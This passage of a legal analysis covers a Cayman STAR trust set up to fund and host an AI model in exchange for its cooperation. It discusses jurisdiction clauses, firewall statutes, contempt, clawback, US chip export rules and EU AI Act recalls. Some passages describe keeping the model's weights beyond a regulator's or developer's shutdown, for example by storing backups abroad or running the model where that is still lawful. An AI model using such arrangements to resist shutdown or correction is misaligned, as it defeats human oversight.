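The leading authority is *Crociani and others v Crociani and others* (2014), decided by the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Jersey, the Cayman Islands and other British territories. Edoarda Crociani had made a trust in 1987 for her two daughters. In 2010, she and her fellow trustees in Jersey moved nearly all its assets to a second trust, and in 2011 she revoked the second trust and took the assets. The trustees then resigned in favour of a company in Mauritius. When one daughter sued in Jersey, the defendants argued that the deed required her to sue in Mauritius. Under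 the deed, the new trustee's country became the "forum for the administration" of the trust, and everyone's rights were subject to "the exclusive jurisdiction of and construed only according to the law of" that country.

The judges held that none of this wording specified a court. They read "forum for the administration" as the place where trustees manage the trust, which can matter for tax, and noted that a drafter who meant courts would probably have written "courts". They read the words about exclusive jurisdiction to mean that one country's law governs the whole trust.

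They added that even a genuine exclusive clause carries less weight in a trust than in a contract. A party to a contract who sues in the wrong court must normally show strong reasons for doing so, because they agreed to the clause. A beneficiary has made no such agreement, and courts have a duty to supervise trusts but not contracts. In this case, Jersey law governed most of the claims, the documents were probably in Jersey, and the trustees had written that they were willing to explain themselves to the Jersey court. The case for Mauritius rested largely on Mrs Crociani's long holidays there.

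Slightly different wording produced a different result in *HSBC International Trustee v Tan Poh Lee* (2019). A beneficiary of a Cayman family trust sued in Singapore to make the trustee pay out most of the fund. According to *Firewall And Forum Clauses* (2020), an article by the trustee's law firm, Ogier, the beneficiary wanted the money sent to an outsider's bank account to pay for constructing a building the trust did not own. The deed made "the Courts of the Cayman Islands" the initial forum for administration, and separately let the trustee carry out "general administration" anywhere. Kawaley held that the forum clause and section 90 together gave the Cayman court exclusive jurisdiction over all significant questions of administration.

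The Stingray deed also named the Cayman courts, but the guardian was challenging the trust as an outsider, and Kawaley held that someone who claims nothing under a deed is not bound by its choice of court. *Trusts and jurisdiction clauses* (Soh, 2020) describes a third result, from Singapore. In *Ivanishvili v Credit Suisse Trust*, the court accepted that a similar clause concerned jurisdiction, but did not accept that it gave one court exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute between the trustees and the beneficiaries.

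For the example trust, the deed should give "the courts of the Cayman Islands" exclusive jurisdiction over its validity, administration and enforcement, and should name the place of administration in a separate clause. The jurisdiction clause should work well against the enforcer. The reasons in *Crociani* for holding beneficiaries less strictly to such a clause apply less to someone who accepted a post under the deed, particularly if that person signed it. But the clause will not bind the developer's creditors, who are the most likely to claim that the trust is void.

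### Whether the trustee should appear abroad

A trustee that ignores a foreign lawsuit may lose by default. The Stingray trustee defended the Milan case because the guardian could otherwise have obtained an Italian judgment and enforced it against the assets in Switzerland. But a trustee that defends a case on its merits usually submits to the foreign court's authority, and the winner may then ask the home court to hold the trustee to the result.

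Offshore courts disagree about how much it matters whether a trustee submitted to the foreign court. In *Re A Trust* (2016), a Cayman judge said that the firewall made an English order unenforceable whether or not the trustee had submitted, but warned that a trustee that did submit could face conflicting duties under the order and its own trust. Mondaq contrasts this with Jersey, where the court said in 2006 that a trustee that had submitted voluntarily "would be in some difficulty" if it later resisted the foreign order. But *Fighting firewalls*, an article by the law firm Carey Olsen, cites a later Jersey case as showing that submission does not make a foreign decision enforceable if the foreign court failed to apply Jersey law. In Guernsey, the effect of submission on the firewall is still an open question, according to *Wilberforce Jersey Conference 2026* (Houghton, Holmes and colleagues).

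The Cayman remarks predate the Stingray ruling, and trustees can rely on them less now. If a foreign court applies Cayman law properly and the trustee has argued its case there, the trustee has few grounds left to ask the Cayman court to reject the judgment.

Suppose a creditor of the developer sues the trustee in London for the whole $20 million. If the trustee stays away, it risks its $3 million of English servers but keeps its best arguments for protecting the $8 million in the Cayman Islands. Defending the claim might save the servers, but losing would put more of the Cayman money at risk. Before choosing, the trustee should ask the home court whether to take part in the lawsuit at the fund's expense, which lawyers call a *Beddoe* application. A trustee that doesn't ask may have to pay the costs itself if the court later decides that it acted unreasonably.

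### Questions peculiar to STAR trusts

A trustee has a better chance of keeping a case in the home court if the dispute depends on a distinctive feature of a STAR trust. Kawaley drew this distinction in a 2023 decision of the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, *In the Matter of the G Trust*.

The G Trust is a STAR trust with human beneficiaries, and most of its assets are shares in the companies behind a family business. An older Hong Kong trust used to hold those shares. After the head of one branch of the family died suddenly, that branch sued in Hong Kong, claiming that the transfer to the G Trust was invalid. Everyone agreed that the Hong Kong court should decide who owned the shares. The Cayman court let the trustee take part in that case at the fund's expense, provided it stayed neutral.

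The trustee also wanted the Cayman court to correct the deed that added the beneficiaries, because words such as "spouses" and "children" might mean different things in the two trusts. The dissenting branch thought this could wait. Kawaley let the trustee go ahead, partly because the Hong Kong court might become the better place to decide the question if the trustee delayed. He said that public policy favours a Cayman hearing more strongly for distinctive questions about STAR trusts, or novel points on the exclusion of foreign law, than for general trust disputes. A Cayman judge needs no expert evidence on Cayman law and is normally the right person to develop it.

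The status of the foreign case can still outweigh this policy. In July 2021, Kawaley had relied on the policy when he let the trustee of another STAR trust seek a Cayman ruling. A year later, his colleague Mr Justice Doyle halted what appears to be the resulting case in favour of England, where the wider dispute had been running since June 2019.

A home court can also try to stop a foreign case by ordering the people behind it not to continue (an anti-suit injunction). On 12 December 2023, a day after the Cayman court formally left the G Trust's trustee in charge of the disputed shares, the dissenting branch asked the Hong Kong court to appoint a receiver over them. Kawaley ordered the branch to stop two days later, and it withdrew the request. It tried again within ten days of its first attempt. Kawaley let the trustee seek a second injunction and granted it, explaining in *In the Matter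 of the G Trust* (Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, 2024) why he had let the trustee apply and calling the branch's renewed attempt an apparent abuse of process. The branch challenged the second injunction, and the parties resolved the challenge by consent in March 2024.

Even then, the two courts' roles were not entirely clear. According to a later costs ruling by the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, *Re G Trust* (2024), the parties still disagreed about whether the Cayman court's supervision of the trustee covered concerns about how the underlying businesses were run.

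The injunctions had force because the branch had taken part in the Cayman case and agreed to the terms of the order it was undermining. A creditor in California that had never appeared in the Cayman Islands and owned nothing there could probably ignore such an injunction.

The litigation also shows how much a STAR trust depends on its enforcer in court. Ogier's *STARs align* (2026) reports that Kawaley considered a beneficiary's voice "far more muted" in a STAR trust than in an ordinary one, and that an enforcer's impartial views could carry considerable weight. In a pure purpose trust, the enforcer may be the only one in court who can contradict the trustee. The developer therefore has another reason not to appoint one of its own employees as enforcer.

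### When the home court refuses

In the HSBC case, the Singapore court had refused to pause its proceedings and had set a tight timetable, so the trustee asked the Cayman court in advance how it would treat a Singapore order. According to Carey Olsen's *Firewalls and Foreign Courts*, the Cayman court would neither recognise nor enforce the order if the Singapore court did not apply Cayman law. Kawaley based this partly on public policy, objecting to a foreign court trying to "effectively administer a Cayman Islands trust without applying Cayman Islands law". If the Singapore court did apply Cayman law, he said only that the Cayman court "may" refuse the order, since nobody had fully argued the point.

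This reliance on public policy could fill the possible gap in section 91. If an English court voided the trust of the English servers and ordered the trustee to pay $3 million to the developer's liquidator, the Cayman court could refuse on public policy grounds to enforce the judgment, even if section 93 did not bar enforcement. The liquidator would reply that the English court had decided only that no trust existed and was not administering one. That reply is weak, because voiding a Cayman trust under English law interferes with it more than ordering a payment from it would. But the HSBC ruling is not a strong precedent, because Kawaley heard the case after refusing to give the beneficiary more time to find a lawyer.

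He also offered a way to avoid the conflict. If the Singapore court kept the case, the Cayman court was willing to act as its "auxiliary" and answer the questions of Cayman law. Jersey's court had made a similar suggestion to English divorce courts, and the English Court of Appeal called that suggestion important in *Charman v Charman*. Carey Olsen notes that the HSBC ruling does not explain how the arrangement would work, but it could still be useful for an AI trust. An English judge deciding whether "furthering the model's considered interests" was a valid purpose under Cayman law could send that question to the Cayman court instead of choosing between two expert witnesses.

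An older case shows that a home court may decline to order disclosure as well as enforcement. In *In re H* (1996), an American grand jury demanded details of a Cayman trust's assets, presuming that the settlor still owned them. Smellie (2012), then the Cayman Islands' chief justice, recalls in *A new world of trust litigation* that the Cayman court declined to direct the trustee to disclose those details. Cayman law governed whether the settlor still owned the assets, and nobody had yet decided that question. The American case against the trust assets went no further.

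### When home law leads to the same result

A firewall does not stop a home court from doing what a foreign court wanted if local law independently allows it. Jersey's best-known example is the 2008 litigation between the Mubaraks, a divorcing couple, over the IMK Family Trust. An English court had made an order in the wife's favour that required changes to the trust. The Jersey court distinguished a variation imposed by a foreign court from an alteration that the beneficiaries accept. Under Jersey law, the beneficiaries of a trust can change its terms if they all agree. According to Smellie, the court found that they had consented and gave effect to the English order on that basis.

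This route does not exist for a pure purpose trust, because such a trust has no beneficiaries who could consent. A foreign claimant will therefore find it harder to reach the trust's assets. The trustee also cannot settle a dispute by getting everyone to agree to new terms, unless the deed gives someone the power to amend it.

In 2015, the Cayman and Jersey firewalls conflicted. The trustees of a Cayman trust for employees had moved assets into three Jersey trusts, which could also benefit the employees' dependants. The Cayman deed did not allow dependants to benefit, and the transfers exposed the trustees to a large British tax bill. Read literally, each jurisdiction's statute required its own law to determine whether the transfers were valid. The Cayman court applied Cayman law as the more closely connected law and declared the transfers void, adding that it would have reached the same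 result under Jersey law. The Jersey court then recognised the ruling, because the transfer documents expressly chose Cayman law and Jersey's firewall makes an exception for such a choice. A trustee that moves an AI model's fund from a Cayman trust to a Jersey one should therefore state in each transfer document which law governs it.

Creditors have also won under home law. In *TMSF v Demirel* (2011), a Turkish banking regulator had a money judgment against a man who had kept the power to revoke his Cayman trusts. The Privy Council treated the power as his property and allowed a receiver to take it over, revoke the trusts and use their assets to pay the judgment. The firewall did not help him, because the regulator did not need to show that the trusts were invalid. A developer that kept a similar power, perhaps in case the model turned out to have cheated, would expose the whole fund to its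 creditors. Giving the power to an independent enforcer who must use it only for the trust's purpose would be safer, because the ruling concerned a power that its holder could use for his own benefit.

The position in the British Virgin Islands is less clear. McIntyre and Drayton write that *Mezhprom v Lenux*, a recent decision there, has raised several questions about enforcing foreign judgments in places with firewalls. They add that it highlights problems for offshore trustees in places without firewalls. These problems could matter if the trustee of a Cayman trust moves elsewhere.

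### The objection that no court has tested

No reported case appears to have tested a firewall against the objection that foreign law has no purpose trusts. The Stingray dispute was about the settlor's consent, the HSBC dispute about a payment, and the Mubarak dispute about a divorce. The Hong Kong case does involve a STAR trust, the G Trust, but it is about whether the trust ever acquired the shares. Ogier refers to STAR trusts' "international recognition from foreign courts", but the only litigation it describes is the G Trust's.

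Section 90 should defeat the objection in the Cayman court, but it is harder to predict whether that court would proceed if a foreign court were already considering the same question.

A home court can halt a case in favour of a foreign court, or pause it until the foreign court has ruled. Houghton and colleagues explain that judges in Jersey and Guernsey weigh the risk of inconsistent decisions, the duplicated cost and the overlap between the two cases. Waiting achieves little if the firewall would then stop the home court from recognising the foreign judgment, so a court whose firewall clearly covers purpose trusts, as Jersey's does, has a reason not to wait. A Cayman judge who read section 91 narrowly would have less reason to refuse a pause.

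### Taking a home judgment abroad

Suppose the trustee obtains a Cayman judgment that the trust is valid and wants courts in England and Germany to accept it. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which was partly designed for such cases, requires member countries to recognise many of each other's civil judgments. It came into force for the United Kingdom on 1 July 2025.

Article 5(1)(k) covers judgments on whether a trust is valid, what its terms mean, what effects it has and how it is run or changed. As under the Trusts Convention, the settlor must have created the trust voluntarily, and there must be written evidence of it. When the case began, the trust instrument must have designated the country whose court gave the judgment, either as the place whose courts decide such disputes or as the trust's principal place of administration. The designation of a place of administration can be implied,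 so a "forum for administration" clause might qualify even if a judge followed *Crociani* and held that it did not choose a court.

The treaty does not appear to help a Cayman trustee yet. In May 2026, Houghton and colleagues listed the other parties as the European Union's member states, Albania, Andorra, Montenegro, Ukraine and Uruguay. The United Kingdom does not appear to have extended the treaty to the Cayman Islands, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, Jersey or Guernsey. Whether another country recognises a Cayman judgment therefore depends on that country's ordinary rules. An English court would ask whether the losing party had submitted to the Cayman court or was in the Cayman Islands when the case began. A German court would normally also ask whether Cayman courts recognise German judgments in return.

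Even an extension would help only in some disputes. Article 5(1)(k) covers only the internal aspects of a trust, between people "who are or were within the trust relationship". That clearly includes the trustee and the enforcer, and presumably the developer as settlor, but not a supplier trying to seize the servers. The judgment might bind the developer's liquidator if the liquidator argues that the trust failed and the fund therefore belongs to the developer, because that claim is really the developer's own. If the liquidator instead relies on bankruptcy law to undo the transfer, the treaty does not apply, because it excludes insolvency.

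Joining would also have a drawback for the offshore territories, because they would have to recognise qualifying judgments from other member countries, including some that their firewalls now require them to refuse.

A trustee might want its home court to declare the trust valid before any creditor sues, so that it can rely on the declaration later. Courts can be wary of such requests. In *ACE European Group v Howden North America* (2012), the English Court of Appeal saw no useful purpose in declarations sought only to block a future American judgment. The trustee would do better to bring a real question about the trust's administration, such as whether it may spend $6 million on German servers, and ask the court to confirm the trust's validity in the same proceeding. An English judge could then use the ruling as strong evidence of Cayman law, but would still have to decide whether English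 public policy allows the trust to take effect in England.

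## Foreign orders, bankruptcy and state control of the assets

A foreign court can defeat a trust without deciding whether it is valid. It can order someone within its jurisdiction to bring the assets back, or undo the transfer that funded the trust. Regulators can also stop hardware from running, whoever owns it. A Cayman judgment in the trustee's favour does little to stop either the court or the regulators.

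### Orders against the person

An order against the person requires someone to act, even if the assets are abroad, and a court can fine or jail them for contempt if they disobey. The best-known American example involving an offshore trust is *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Denyse and Michael Anderson's company ran a Ponzi scheme. It sold investments in late-night television advertising and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. The company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions, and the Andersons held their profits in a Cook Islands trust they had created in 1995. In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, sued them, and a Nevada judge ordered them to bring their foreign assets to the United States.

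Under the trust deed, a court order threatening the assets was an "event of duress", which removed the Andersons as co-trustees and left a Cook Islands company in sole charge. When the Andersons faxed the company to ask for the money, it refused and removed them. They told the judge that they could not comply.

Inability to comply is normally a defence to civil contempt. But the Ninth Circuit required the Andersons to prove their inability "categorically and in detail", and set an especially high burden for offshore trusts because a settlor can request the money knowing that the trustee will refuse. The Andersons failed because they were also the trust's protectors, with power to appoint new trustees and to certify that no event of duress had occurred. When the FTC revealed this, they immediately tried to resign as protectors, which suggested that they knew the power mattered. They had also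 previously drawn over $1 million from the trust to pay taxes.

The judge jailed them on 17 June 1998 for failing to return money that the FTC put at almost $1.3 million. He ordered their release that December, although they were still in contempt. According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, the trustee handed over $1.2 million in December 2002 to end a separate FTC lawsuit in the Cook Islands.

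The Eleventh Circuit's *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), an appeal from Florida, went further. Lawrence put about $7 million into an offshore trust in January 1991, two months before he lost a $20.4 million arbitration. Later amendments barred the use of his powers under duress and excluded him as a beneficiary. After he filed for bankruptcy in 1997, the bankruptcy court applied Florida law instead of the Mauritius law named in the deed, and held that the trust's assets belonged to his bankruptcy estate. It ordered him to hand them over, and when he did not, it jailed him and fined him $10,000 a day.

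Lawrence had kept the power to appoint trustees, who could have made him a beneficiary again, so the Eleventh Circuit agreed that he still controlled the money. It added that even a genuine inability to comply would have been no defence, because he had created it himself. The Ninth Circuit had left that question open. The Eleventh Circuit also warned that jail for civil contempt must end once it no longer has a realistic chance of making the person comply. According to an article from ABI, an association of American insolvency professionals, a court released Lawrence on that ground in December 2006, after about six and a quarter years.

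A corporate settlor with no power over the trust is much safer. The developer in the example is not a beneficiary, and it can produce the deed to show why it cannot comply. A judge can fine a company but not jail it, and can jail officers who refuse to do something within their power. The rule on self-created impossibility remains a risk. Read literally, it would apply to every settlor of an irrevocable trust, since giving the assets away makes it impossible to return them. But the court relied on Lawrence's expectation that he would lose the arbitration. A developer should be able to distinguish the case if it funded the trust before any dispute was in sight, but probably not if it did so a month before a large judgment.

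The developer may also have more power than it realises. If it decides whether the model kept its side of the deal, that power resembles the Andersons' right to certify that there was no duress. If it can cancel the trustee's licence to run the model, a court could order it to cancel the licence.

A Californian judge may also try to compel an enforcer who lives in California to replace the trustee, if the deed lets the enforcer do so without going to court. The judge would have less reason to do this than in *Lawrence*, because the enforcer owes the creditors nothing and must act for the trust's purpose. It is still safer to choose an enforcer and a trustee with no home or office in the country where the developer's creditors are likely to sue. A duress clause is a poor substitute, since the judges in both cases treated it as part of a scheme to frustrate them.

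### Seizing the servers

A court in the country where the servers are can act without the trustee's cooperation. It can send a bailiff, forbid the trustee to move the machines or order the data centre to cut off access. Even if the trustee eventually wins, the model may have been offline for a year and the hardware will be worth much less.

A freeze on money can have the same effect. In January 2012, American prosecutors charged the file-sharing company Megaupload and had its assets frozen. Megaupload had been renting more than 1,000 servers from a hosting company in Virginia, which then had to store them without payment while lawyers argued over the data. Customers who were not accused of anything could not get their files back. The following year, a Dutch hosting company wiped several hundred other Megaupload servers. If a court froze the example trust's cash and the trustee stopped paying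 its German data centre, the trust could lose its copy of the weights.

A bailiff may take the trustee's machines by mistake if they share racks with the developer's or still carry the developer's labels. The trustee can keep invoices and serial numbers ready so it can object quickly, and it can pay for hosting in advance. It can also keep a second copy of the weights in another country if its licence permits.

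### Undoing the transfer to the trust

If the developer goes bankrupt, its liquidator can try to recover ("claw back") what it gave the trust. US law provides two main grounds. The first is that the developer intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, which judges infer from circumstances such as a pending lawsuit, secrecy, or the developer keeping control of what it gave away. The second ground requires no bad intent. The liquidator must show that the developer received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was in financial trouble, meaning it was insolvent, had too little capital for its business or was taking on debts it could not expect to pay.

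| Law | What the claimant must prove | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US Bankruptcy Code, section 548 | Either of the two grounds | Transfer within 2 years before the bankruptcy filing |
| Same section, trusts for the settlor's own benefit | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud | Transfer within 10 years before the filing |
| State law, which a US liquidator can also use | Usually either of the two grounds | Usually 4 years from the transfer |
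| Cayman statute on fraudulent dispositions | Intent to defraud and a transfer at an undervalue | 6 years from the transfer |
| Cook Islands International Trusts Act | Beyond reasonable doubt, that the settlor's main aim was to defraud this creditor and that the transfer left too little to pay the claim | Generally 1 year from the transfer, and no claim if the transfer came more than 2 years after the creditor's right to sue arose |

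Suppose the developer funds the trust in March 2027 and files for bankruptcy in June 2029. The two-year period has passed, but a liquidator could still challenge the transfer under California law. The ten-year rule, which the liquidator used in *Huber*, should not apply because the developer is not a beneficiary.

Winning in the United States would not give the liquidator the $8 million in the Cayman Islands. In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce a New York bankruptcy court's clawback judgment against people in England who had not submitted to the New York court's authority. A Cayman court would probably follow that reasoning, so the liquidator would have to sue there under the Cayman statute. That statute requires both intent and undervalue, and it protects only creditors whose claims, including contingent ones, existed at the time of the transfer and were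 known to the developer.

The English servers, worth $3 million, are more exposed. Under section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986, an English court can undo a transfer at an undervalue if one of its purposes was to put assets beyond the reach of creditors. The debtor need not have been insolvent, and there is no fixed look-back period, although ordinary limitation periods apply.

An English court may also find that the settlor never gave the assets away. Sergei Pugachev, the founder of a failed Russian bank, had put assets worth about $95 million into five New Zealand trusts. He was their protector and one of their beneficiaries, and could remove the trustees. In *Pugachev* (2017), Mr Justice Birss held that the deeds, properly read, left Pugachev in control, so the assets were still his. If the judge had read the deeds differently, he would have found the trusts a sham and also set the transfers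 aside under section 423. The example developer is not a beneficiary, so its case is much stronger, but a power to dismiss the trustee at will would make its trust look more like Pugachev's.

A trustee can best deal with clawback before it accepts the money. It should ask for recent accounts and board minutes explaining the gift, and refuse a transfer from a developer that is missing payments or facing a lawsuit that would make it insolvent if it lost. A US court can order the first recipient of a voidable transfer to repay its value even if the recipient has already spent the money, so a trustee with doubts about the developer's finances should leave much of the fund unspent for the first four years.

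### Whether a model's cooperation counts as value

If the model's help was worth $20 million to the developer, the second American ground for clawback fails even if the developer was insolvent.

The Bankruptcy Code defines value mainly as property or the payment or securing of a debt. The liquidator would argue that the developer owed the model nothing, since a model cannot make a contract. The developer also had control of the model and its output already, so it had paid for something it could have taken for free.

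The trustee can reasonably answer that the question is what the developer received. American courts accept indirect benefits from someone other than the recipient of the money if those benefits are concrete and measurable, and a report of a hidden security hole could qualify. The developer may have owned the model, but it did not have the information, and the premise of the deal is that the developer could not get that information by giving orders.

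Timing makes this answer harder to defend, because courts measure value at the date of the transfer. If the developer pays first, it gets only a chance of cooperation. In *In re R.M.L.* (1996), a company had paid fees for a loan commitment with so many conditions that the loan was unlikely to go ahead. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware accepted that an opportunity can have value, but found this one worth far less than the fees. A chance that a possibly deceptive model will be honest is at least as hard to value. If the model cooperates first, the benefit is easier to measure, but the payment then looks like a gift, because the developer had no legal duty to pay for past help.

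Much of the benefit would also go to other people. In the illustration by Stastny and colleagues, the main gain is a better chance that humans keep control. That is very valuable to the world, but the developer's creditors cannot collect it. The Code protects some charitable donations from clawback on the second ground, but only those made by individuals.

Suppose the model's reports saved the developer $5 million and the trust received $20 million. A court would probably find that the developer did not receive reasonably equivalent value, and the trustee might not even get credit for the $5 million. A recipient who took in good faith can keep assets up to the value it gave, but this trustee gave nothing, and the model, which produced the reports, was not the recipient.

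A contract between the developer and the trustee would improve the trustee's position. While solvent, the developer could agree to pay set amounts when an independent assessor confirms particular results. In return, the trustee could agree to hire the assessor and administer the scheme. Each later payment would discharge a debt, which counts as value. The liquidator could still challenge the contract itself as a bad bargain, but the time limits for doing so would run from the date of signing. The liquidator could also still challenge payments made shortly before bankruptcy, under the separate rules against favouring one creditor over others.

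Without such a contract, a court would probably treat most of the fund as a gift. But a solvent company can give money away, so the developer's financial health at the time of the transfer matters more than the price of the model's help.

### Export controls on the trust's chips

American export rules apply to advanced chips wherever they go and whoever owns them. But the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that since 2009 the US government had not treated renting out computing power as an export, which left a large gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that gap.

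Under the new rule, a party needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance". One Nvidia H100 chip has just under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, the trust's $10 million of German and English servers contain fewer than 270.

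A trustee that only runs the model on its own servers should therefore not need a licence under this part of the rule. It may need one if it rents out spare capacity to raise money, because the rule covers a later change of use, even by someone who had no part in the original export. The rule also adds up the computing power supplied across linked data centres, so a small trust inside a large network could be part of a supply that exceeds the threshold. Data centres that were already supplying such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. The trustee should find out who ultimately owns each customer and reserve the right to cut a customer off.

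The location of the trustee's parent company also matters. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau confirmed that exporting advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the restricted group requires a licence, wherever the company itself is. A Cayman trustee that belongs to a Hong Kong trust group would therefore need to buy replacement servers from suppliers with a licence.

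The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. A California developer can use this exception, but a Cayman trustee with no American parent cannot. Giving the trustee servers already in Singapore could therefore require a licence, because American rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, reports that server makers including Dell and Supermicro have been told to suspend shipments to four of the five countries. A trustee with servers in those four countries may struggle to replace them even if it has done nothing wrong.

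The new rule makes it easier for a trustee to keep a backup copy of the weights abroad, although other export rules may still apply. According to Morrison Foerster, it removes the export classification for AI model weights that the government created in January 2025. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so a trustee should check it again before buying hardware.

### AI regulation and shutdown orders

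Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Owning servers in Germany or renting them out does not make the trustee a provider. If the trustee runs the model itself, it is probably a "deployer". A deployer's duties are fairly light unless it uses the model for something the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The trustee could become a provider by offering the model to the public under its own name.

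The trustee's copy may still be at risk if the Commission orders the developer to recall the model. Nobody has tested how a recall would apply to weights on someone else's disks. If the developer had granted an irrevocable licence, it might be unable to comply and would have a strong reason to pressure the trustee. The licence should therefore allow suspension only when a regulator requires it. The trustee could then run the model on its English servers, although the Act can still apply if people in the EU use the output.

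Future laws may target whoever operates the hardware. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models. It applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, hundreds of times more than the trust's servers, but it could easily have covered a cloud company that supplied the trust. Under such a law, a trustee that rents all its computing power could lose it without receiving an order itself.

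If the trustee receives a valid shutdown order, it can either store the weights offline, keep the money invested and wait, or run the model in a country where that is still lawful. The deed should expressly allow a pause so that nobody can argue that the purpose has failed and the fund should return to the developer. If the purpose becomes unlawful or impossible to carry out, the Cayman statute requires the trustee to ask the court to adapt the trust, unless the deed already provides a way to do so.

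## Holding assets so that fewer courts need to recognise the trust

Many of the trust's difficulties abroad arise because the trustee itself owns hardware in a country that may not recognise the trust. The usual remedy is to put a company between the trustee and the hardware. The developer pays cash into the trustee's Cayman account, the trustee uses part of it to buy all the shares in a new Cayman company, and the company buys or rents the servers.

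If a company owns the servers and the trustee owns only the company's shares, a German court has no trust to classify. Someone who wins a lawsuit against the trustee over another client cannot attach the company's servers in Frankfurt. They would have to pursue the shares, which are in the Cayman Islands, where the court treats them as part of a separate fund. Hayton doubts that a settlor can give English property directly to a STAR trust, but accepts that a company held in the trust can buy such property with Cayman money.

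The company also makes it easier to replace the trustee. The old trustee transfers the shares to the new one, and the Cayman company updates its register. If the trustee owned the servers directly, it would have to repeat the German and English steps for transferring ownership.

### Ownerless companies in finance

Banks and airlines have used this arrangement for decades. They call the company an "orphan" because its shares belong to a trust rather than to the sponsor, the business that set the company up. If the sponsor goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot claim the company's assets merely because the sponsor arranged the deal.

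Mourant's *Aircraft financing* describes the Cayman version, in which a company borrows money, buys an aircraft and leases it to an airline, while a professional trustee holds the company's shares on a charitable trust or a STAR trust. Conyers' *Aircraft Registration and Finance in Bermuda* (2013) traces Bermuda's use of purpose trusts as neutral owners to its 1989 statute. Aircraft are a useful comparison for servers because both are valuable, movable and often in countries without purpose trusts.

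Irish figures show the scale of the practice. Martin (2024), in *How choice of definition alters the role of SPEs in Ireland*, found that orphans held 78% of the assets of Irish special purpose companies with foreign sponsors at the end of 2023, or about €770 billion. The whole sector has since grown to €1,343 billion across almost 4,000 companies in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Special Purpose Entities* (2026).

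These figures are good evidence that lenders and regulators accept the companies, but weaker evidence about the trusts that own them. In aircraft deals covering a whole portfolio, the trust is almost always charitable, according to Milbank's *US Risk Retention Aircraft White Paper*. The shares are also usually worth very little, because the lenders are entitled to nearly everything the company earns, and nobody has much reason to attack a trust over a few thousand dollars. By contrast, the shares in the example trust would be worth $12 million if the company held all the servers and the computing credit.

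A closer example is a Bermuda dispute over the wealth of the two brothers who founded Formosa Plastics, one of Taiwan's largest business groups. They put much of it into five Bermuda purpose trusts, whose trustees hold companies in the British Virgin Islands that own shares in the group. A son of each brother sued to recover the assets for the heirs. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Wong Wen Young v Grand View PTC Limited et al* (2022), Kawaley, who also decided the Stingray and G Trust cases, valued the assets at no less than US$14 billion. He upheld the trusts but set aside the transfer of one brother's half of the assets in the fifth, because that brother had died and nobody had obtained his estate's authority.

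Kawaley applied the laws of Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands, not Taiwanese law, to the sons' claims. The trusts survived even though the people running them were hardly independent. Baker McKenzie, which acted for the main claimant, complains in *Wong v. Grand view & others* (2022) that the same few relatives served as directors, enforcers and protectors. The ruling may not be final, because the Court of Appeal heard the case in January 2025 and Wasty, van Overdijk and colleagues were still expecting its judgment when they wrote in *Litigation 2026*. One issue is whether a single trust can combine charitable and non-charitable purposes, so a developer using Bermuda law should keep the two in separate trusts.

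Holding the assets through intermediate companies gave the sons another argument. They claimed that some transfers of the British Virgin Islands shares were void under an English statute of 1677 that requires writing. Two historians gave evidence about when the islands became a colony, to help decide whether the statute applied there. Kawaley found that it did, but that these transfers did not need separate writing.

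A more recent ruling gives another reason to use a Cayman company for a Cayman trust. Creditors with a $1.6 billion arbitration award wanted to reach shares in a British Virgin Islands company that another man allegedly held for their debtor. He objected that Iraqi law governed any such trust and that Iraq has no trusts. According to Blackstone Chambers, the court held that local law decides whether a trust of local shares is valid, whatever law would otherwise govern the trust. That rule protects such a trust from being invalidated under the law of a country that has no trusts. Read literally, though, it could require a Cayman STAR trust of British Virgin Islands shares to meet the British Virgin Islands' conditions for purpose trusts, which are stricter about certainty.

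### Whether Germany accepts the company

Most countries accept a foreign company if it is valid where its founders incorporated it. In Germany, a foreign company's legal capacity normally depends on the law of the place where its managers actually run it, a rule called the seat theory, according to PwC's *Does a letterbox company have legal capacity*. A Cayman company passes this test if its directors make its decisions in the Cayman Islands. If a manager in Frankfurt makes them, German law applies, and the company has not met German requirements for incorporation.

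In 2021, after Brexit, the Munich court of appeal refused to let a British company run from Berlin take part in a lawsuit as a company, according to EAPIL's *Brexit means Brexit* (2021). The court's headnote, published as OLG München's *Brexit means Brexit* (2021), states that German law treats such a company as a partnership or, if it has only one shareholder, as a sole trader's business. *Through the Lense of Austrian Company law* (Vogelauer, 2022) reports that Austria's Supreme Court reached a different conclusion about a similar company a few months later.

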